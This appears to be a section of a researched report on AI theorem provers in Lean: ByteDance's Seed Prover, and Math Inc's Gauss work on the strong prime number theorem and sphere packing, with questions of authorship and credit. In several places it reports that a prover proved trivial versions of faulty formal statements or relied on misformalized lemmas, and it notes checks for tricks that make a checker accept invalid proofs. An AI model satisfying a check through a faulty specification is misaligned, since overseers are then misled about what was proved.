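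Zeyu Zheng (2025) opened a discussion on the Lean Zulip titled *Seed Prover 1.5 proves 11 / 12 Putnam 2025 in 9 hours*. Myers suggested that when strong provers fail on a problem in PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam problems in Lean, the problem may have been misformalized. Zheng Yuan of the ByteDance team replied that a language model had flagged some PutnamBench statements as wrong, but that people had done little to check whether it was right.

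ByteDance had also tried the system on open and formerly open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Before the test, the team removed some statements it knew to be faulty. Even so, *Seed-Prover 1.5* reports that the system proved trivial or simplified versions of some problems because their formal statements were faulty, and it excludes these from its list of 15 solved problems.

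## Gauss and the strong prime number theorem: statements written by an AI system from a human plan

On 11 September 2025 the start-up Math Inc announced that its AI agent Gauss had produced a Lean proof of the strong prime number theorem. Mathematicians have known this theorem for over a century, so the task was to translate a known argument into Lean, rather than to find an answer or invent a proof as in an olympiad problem. Gauss wrote most of the formal statements as well as their proofs.

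### The theorem and its error term

The Lean version uses a weighted count of primes, ψ(x). Each prime p up to x contributes log p to the count, and so does each higher power of p up to x. The ordinary prime number theorem states that ψ(x) is close to x, with an error that becomes negligible compared with x. The strong version limits the size of the error:

```text
ψ(x) = x + O( x · exp(−c · (log x)^(1/2)) )
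```

Here c is some positive constant, and the O means that for large x the error is at most a fixed multiple of the expression in brackets.

The volunteer project that Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao launched in January 2024 had reached a "medium" version of the theorem, with the exponent 1/10 instead of 1/2. If all the unspecified constants were 1, then for x = 10¹⁰⁰ the medium version would allow an error of about 18% of x, while the strong version would allow less than a millionth of x.

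The volunteers had planned to go further. Their blueprint, PrimeNumberTheoremAnd's *Prime Number Theorem And* (2026), describes a route to the square-root form that uses a region of the complex plane where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros, and that first requires a good deal of complex analysis. In *Gauss*, the abstract of a talk at MIT, Lichtman and Han (2025) presented Math Inc's proof as completing the challenge set by Kontorovich and Tao.

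The result was new for Lean, but Song and Yao (2024), in *Prime Number Theorem with Remainder Term*, had already formalized a square-root version in Isabelle, another proof assistant, with an explicit value for the constant c.

### Who wrote what

Math Inc disclosed more about authorship than the olympiad developers did. The notes to its repository, Math Inc's *The strong Prime Number Theorem*, go through the Lean files by name. Auguste Poiroux of Math Inc answered questions on the Lean Zulip on the day of the announcement, in a thread that Poiroux (2025) opened under the title *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*. Together they give this division of labour:

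| Part of the project | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| Blueprint | People, with some informal proofs by a language model |
| Four Lean files on complex analysis and the zeta function | Gauss, both statements and proofs |
| Three Lean files, including the one with the final theorem | The volunteer project; people at Math Inc adapted a few statements, and Gauss repaired the proofs |

The whole development has about 25,000 lines and 1,100 theorems and definitions. Poiroux said Math Inc had not trained Gauss on the volunteers' project.

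The final theorem is therefore based on a statement that people had written, and the main change was the exponent. The origin of this statement matters more than that of the lemmas because no later step tests it. If someone had typed the new exponent as a division of natural numbers, the mistake in Tao's lemma, Lean would have rounded 1/2 down to 0. Since (log x)⁰ is 1, the theorem would then have bounded the error term only by some multiple of x, which is weaker than the ordinary prime number theorem, and Lean would still have accepted a proof of it. Nobody in the thread reported a mistake in the final statement.

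Like the faulty lemmas in Aristotle's proofs, a badly stated lemma here can't do this kind of damage. A reader who only wants to know whether the strong prime number theorem holds can read its statement and the definitions it depends on, and rely on Lean for the other thousand or so statements.

Checking the final theorem does not show whether the blueprint's argument is right. In *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, DeDeo and Duede (2026) set out two separate conditions for a formal proof. It should represent the same theorem as the informal proof, and it should track the same reasoning. Their example is a faulty argument that there are infinitely many primes, which a correct Lean proof of the theorem does not repair. Gauss could likewise have proved the right final theorem by steps that differ from the blueprint's, and only a comparison of the lemmas would reveal this.

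Ching-Tsun Chou, a participant in the thread, asked how Math Inc made sure that the Lean statements matched the blueprint. Poiroux replied that the team had manually checked "critical" statements. He did not list them or name the people who checked them. The checkers evidently worked for Math Inc and so had a stake in the result, but the company had published the files, so outsiders could repeat the check.

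### What happened to a misformalized lemma

Gauss worked through the blueprint mainly from the most basic lemmas upwards. When it failed to prove a lemma, it returned an analysis of the failure. Poiroux named three causes: the Lean statement was wrong, the step was too big, or the blueprint contained a mistake. People then rewrote the statement or proof in the blueprint, or added intermediate lemmas. One lemma about antiderivatives, `I_is_antiderivative`, ended up with a network of smaller lemmas beneath it.

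This procedure works when a proof fails. Jason Rute asked about lemmas that are wrong and still provable, and gave a toy example. Suppose that the argument needs the fact that 1/2 is less than 1, and the system writes:

```lean
theorem half_less_than_one : 1/2 < 1 := by norm_num
```

This line doesn't specify real numbers, so Lean uses natural-number division, and the theorem states that 0 is less than 1. Lean accepts the proof, but a later step about the real number 1/2 can't use it.

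Rute wanted to know whether Gauss would then commit to the first version it could prove, leaving a person to find and remove the bad lemma later, or keep several versions and see which one turned out to be useful.

Poiroux confirmed that such cases had occurred "a few times". Gauss sometimes skipped the misformalized lemma in later steps and sometimes used it. Poiroux added that misformalized lemmas are often unprovable, and that people had to intervene when they were. He did not say whether Gauss kept alternative versions. Another participant, Michael Bucko, asked what a proof looked like when it used a misformalized lemma, but nobody in the thread answered.

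Using such a lemma does not invalidate the proof, but the finished repository may contain lemmas that differ from their counterparts in the blueprint, and Math Inc did not say how many. Anyone who reuses a single lemma from the repository in another project has to check its statement first.

### Three weeks and eighteen months

Math Inc reported that the project took three weeks and, according to Rute, contrasted this with the roughly 18 months the volunteers had spent on theirs. He pointed out that the volunteers weren't Lean experts and had joined partly to learn. Other people had formalized the prime number theorem before, probably faster. Gauss also started with the volunteers' definitions and some of their proofs, which the comparison leaves out.

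Rute raised this while trying to interpret a Mastodon post by Tao that he called vague. He thought the post "might (or might not)" refer to Math Inc's project, and that Tao might have had the comparison of times in mind, among other things. Tao's post also mentioned the work of getting code into Mathlib, which a quick proof leaves undone.

According to the repository's notes, people supplied a "high-level blueprint". Adam Topaz, a mathematician, called that description "pretty generous", because an ordinary written proof would leave most of the lemmas implicit. Poiroux agreed that the blueprint was dense compared with those of other projects, but said the gaps between steps grew towards the final theorem, as Gauss improved. DARPA, the American defence research agency, funds Gauss. Slides for one of its research programmes, published by the Topos Institute (2026), describe the year's progress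 in autoformalization as amazing, but note that people had checked or corrected the translations and elaborated the proof by hand.

Other critics looked at the code. Filippo Nuccio searched it for the Lean keywords `structure` and `class`, which people usually use to organise new concepts, and found neither. Rute counted about 30 definitions, all very basic. Wrenna Robson called the result "ugly work" and nearly useless for other projects to build on, though she attributed this to training rather than any fundamental limit. David Renshaw ran an automatic search and found lemmas that duplicated each other or followed trivially from Mathlib.

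Having few definitions is a weakness in a library, but it makes the final theorem easier to check, because its statement needs only familiar objects such as logarithms and ψ(x). Rute thought a project with many definitions, such as the one on Fermat's Last Theorem, would be a very different challenge, and doubted that Math Inc's approach would scale to it. A year later, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, AI agents formalized that theorem in a little under two weeks, using another company's system rather than Math Inc's.

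Much of the reaction was favourable. Topaz still considered the result really impressive. Matthew Ballard expected experts to design the concepts and break up the problem, and AI to fill in the proofs much faster than people could. When Rute asked Kevin Buzzard whether he would be happy or sad if Math Inc beat him to Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard replied that he "would be elated".

Gauss had overtaken Kontorovich's project, and both he and Tao had known about the work for some weeks. Kontorovich called it "a great achievement" that showed how close mathematicians might be to formalizing much more, much faster, but added that there were "many caveats". He promised details within a few days, but they had not appeared in the thread when it ended on 25 September. Math Inc's relations with Tao, at least, did not break down, since IPAM's *Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory network*, a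 later project with Tao as one of its principal investigators, acknowledges Math Inc as its sponsor.

### Sphere packing: people wrote the statement first

Math Inc's next large result concerned the densest way to arrange equal, non-overlapping balls in eight-dimensional space. Maryna Viazovska proved in 2016 that the E₈ packing is the densest, filling π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. In March 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, started a project to formalize the proof in Lean, and Gauss finished the formalization in early 2026.

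This time the authorship of the statement is clear. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, give the main theorem and the definitions behind it, and state that people wrote all of this code before Gauss's work. The theorem itself is short:

```lean
theorem SpherePacking.MainTheorem :
    SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density
```

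The left side is the least upper bound of the densities of all packings in eight dimensions, and the right side is the density of the E₈ packing. The equation's meaning depends on a chain of definitions. A packing is a set of centres with a minimum distance between them, which the code calls the separation. Each ball's radius is half the separation. The density is the share of a large ball that the packing fills, in the limit as the large ball grows.

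An error anywhere in this chain would change the theorem. The paper's prose makes one by giving the radius of each ball as the full separation, which would let neighbouring balls overlap. The Lean code correctly uses half the separation. Someone comparing the two would notice the difference, but would need to understand the geometry to see which was right.

In five days, Gauss expanded the code from about 20,000 lines to 80,000. A later clean-up reduced it to 60,000. Hariharan (2026) opened a thread for questions, *Discussion for Autoformalization*, where Poiroux said that Math Inc had not changed the blueprint or given Gauss any mathematical hints, unlike in the prime number project. He identified the exact public version of the code Gauss had started from, but declined to share the later history of changes.

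Chris Birkbeck, a number theorist on the team, believed that people had written all the key definitions. Using another AI tool, he counted 161 new definitions that Gauss had written, most of them basic. They are used in the proof but not in the main statement.

According to the Sphere Packing Project's published history, the team checked that none of its definitions had changed and that the proof used only Lean's standard axioms. It also looked for programming tricks that might cause the checker to accept an invalid proof. The human-written code served the same purpose as the "challenge file" that Rute had proposed for unsolved problems, because it fixed the statement before the prover began.

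Gauss then took two weeks to formalize the corresponding theorem in 24 dimensions. In Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*, Poiroux said that Gauss had received only the research paper for this task. If so, Gauss presumably wrote the 24-dimensional statement too, although the team already had a general definition of a packing. The article reports that the code has since been verified, but does not identify who compared the statement with the paper.

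### The dispute over credit

The sphere-packing team had welcomed AI. In autumn 2025, Math Inc told the team that Gauss had filled 30 gaps in the code, including a contour integral the team had been stuck on for months. Math Inc contributed some of these proofs and then stopped communicating. On 30 January 2026, its chief executive, Jesse Han, met Hariharan in Pittsburgh and asked for help with dimension 24. Hariharan suggested finishing dimension 8 first, and Han told him that Gauss had already finished it.

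"It was our project; we put a lot of work into it," Hariharan told Scientific American. The team had planned to base a student's thesis on part of the remaining work. Jeremy Avigad, Hariharan's doctoral adviser, used Ballard's phrase "drive-by proving" to describe what Math Inc had done.

Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, explains that the team feared Math Inc would present the result as a success for AI alone, after almost two years of work by people mostly early in their careers. Their larger worry was that the company would declare the project finished. Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem, so in Avigad's view the bare formal proof was "close to worthless". The team wanted to understand the mathematics better and build a library that others could use, and few people would volunteer to tidy up a project considered finished.

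Math Inc cooperated once the team and other Lean users objected. The two sides announced the result together on 23 February. Math Inc's *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* says the company "helped" verify the theorem and credits the team with the blueprint and an extensive codebase. The company also promises further work on the code. Poiroux told Scientific American that the company had been too small to improve Gauss and work with the team at the same time. He said that in their excitement he and his colleagues had not fully considered the consequences, and would be more careful in future.

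The team (Hariharan and colleagues, including Poiroux) calls the collaboration unique and the proof a notable achievement, but also writes that Gauss took a more direct route that did not fully serve the project's aims. Gauss repeated itself, proved trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2, and wrote some proofs hundreds of lines long. The team was still investigating how closely its proof follows the blueprint, which is DeDeo and Duede's tracking condition, even though people had settled what the theorem said.

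Patrick Massot, a topologist and Lean user, was much harsher. Baez (2026), in *AI and formalization*, quotes him as predicting that AI companies, "and especially MathInc", would turn the field into a "giant radioactive wasteland". Massot feared that mathematicians would never get the understanding and accessibility they had hoped for from formalization, and advised young people to choose less prominent projects. Whether his prediction comes true depends on what the companies do after their announcements. Much of the benefit survives if they help turn their proofs into usable libraries, as Math Inc promised, but if they move on to the next famous theorem, that tedious work is left to volunteers.

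Math Inc does not seem to have answered Massot directly, but Han responded to similar criticism. According to a New York Times article of June 2026, Avigad told him at a DARPA meeting that the company's conduct "wasn't good for anybody". Han told the newspaper that the "fear and Ludditivism" he encountered had "hardened my resolve" to use AI to formalize all of mathematics. Michael Harris, a mathematician and fierce critic of the company, quotes both remarks in *This year's NASEM meeting* (Silicon Reckoner, 2026).
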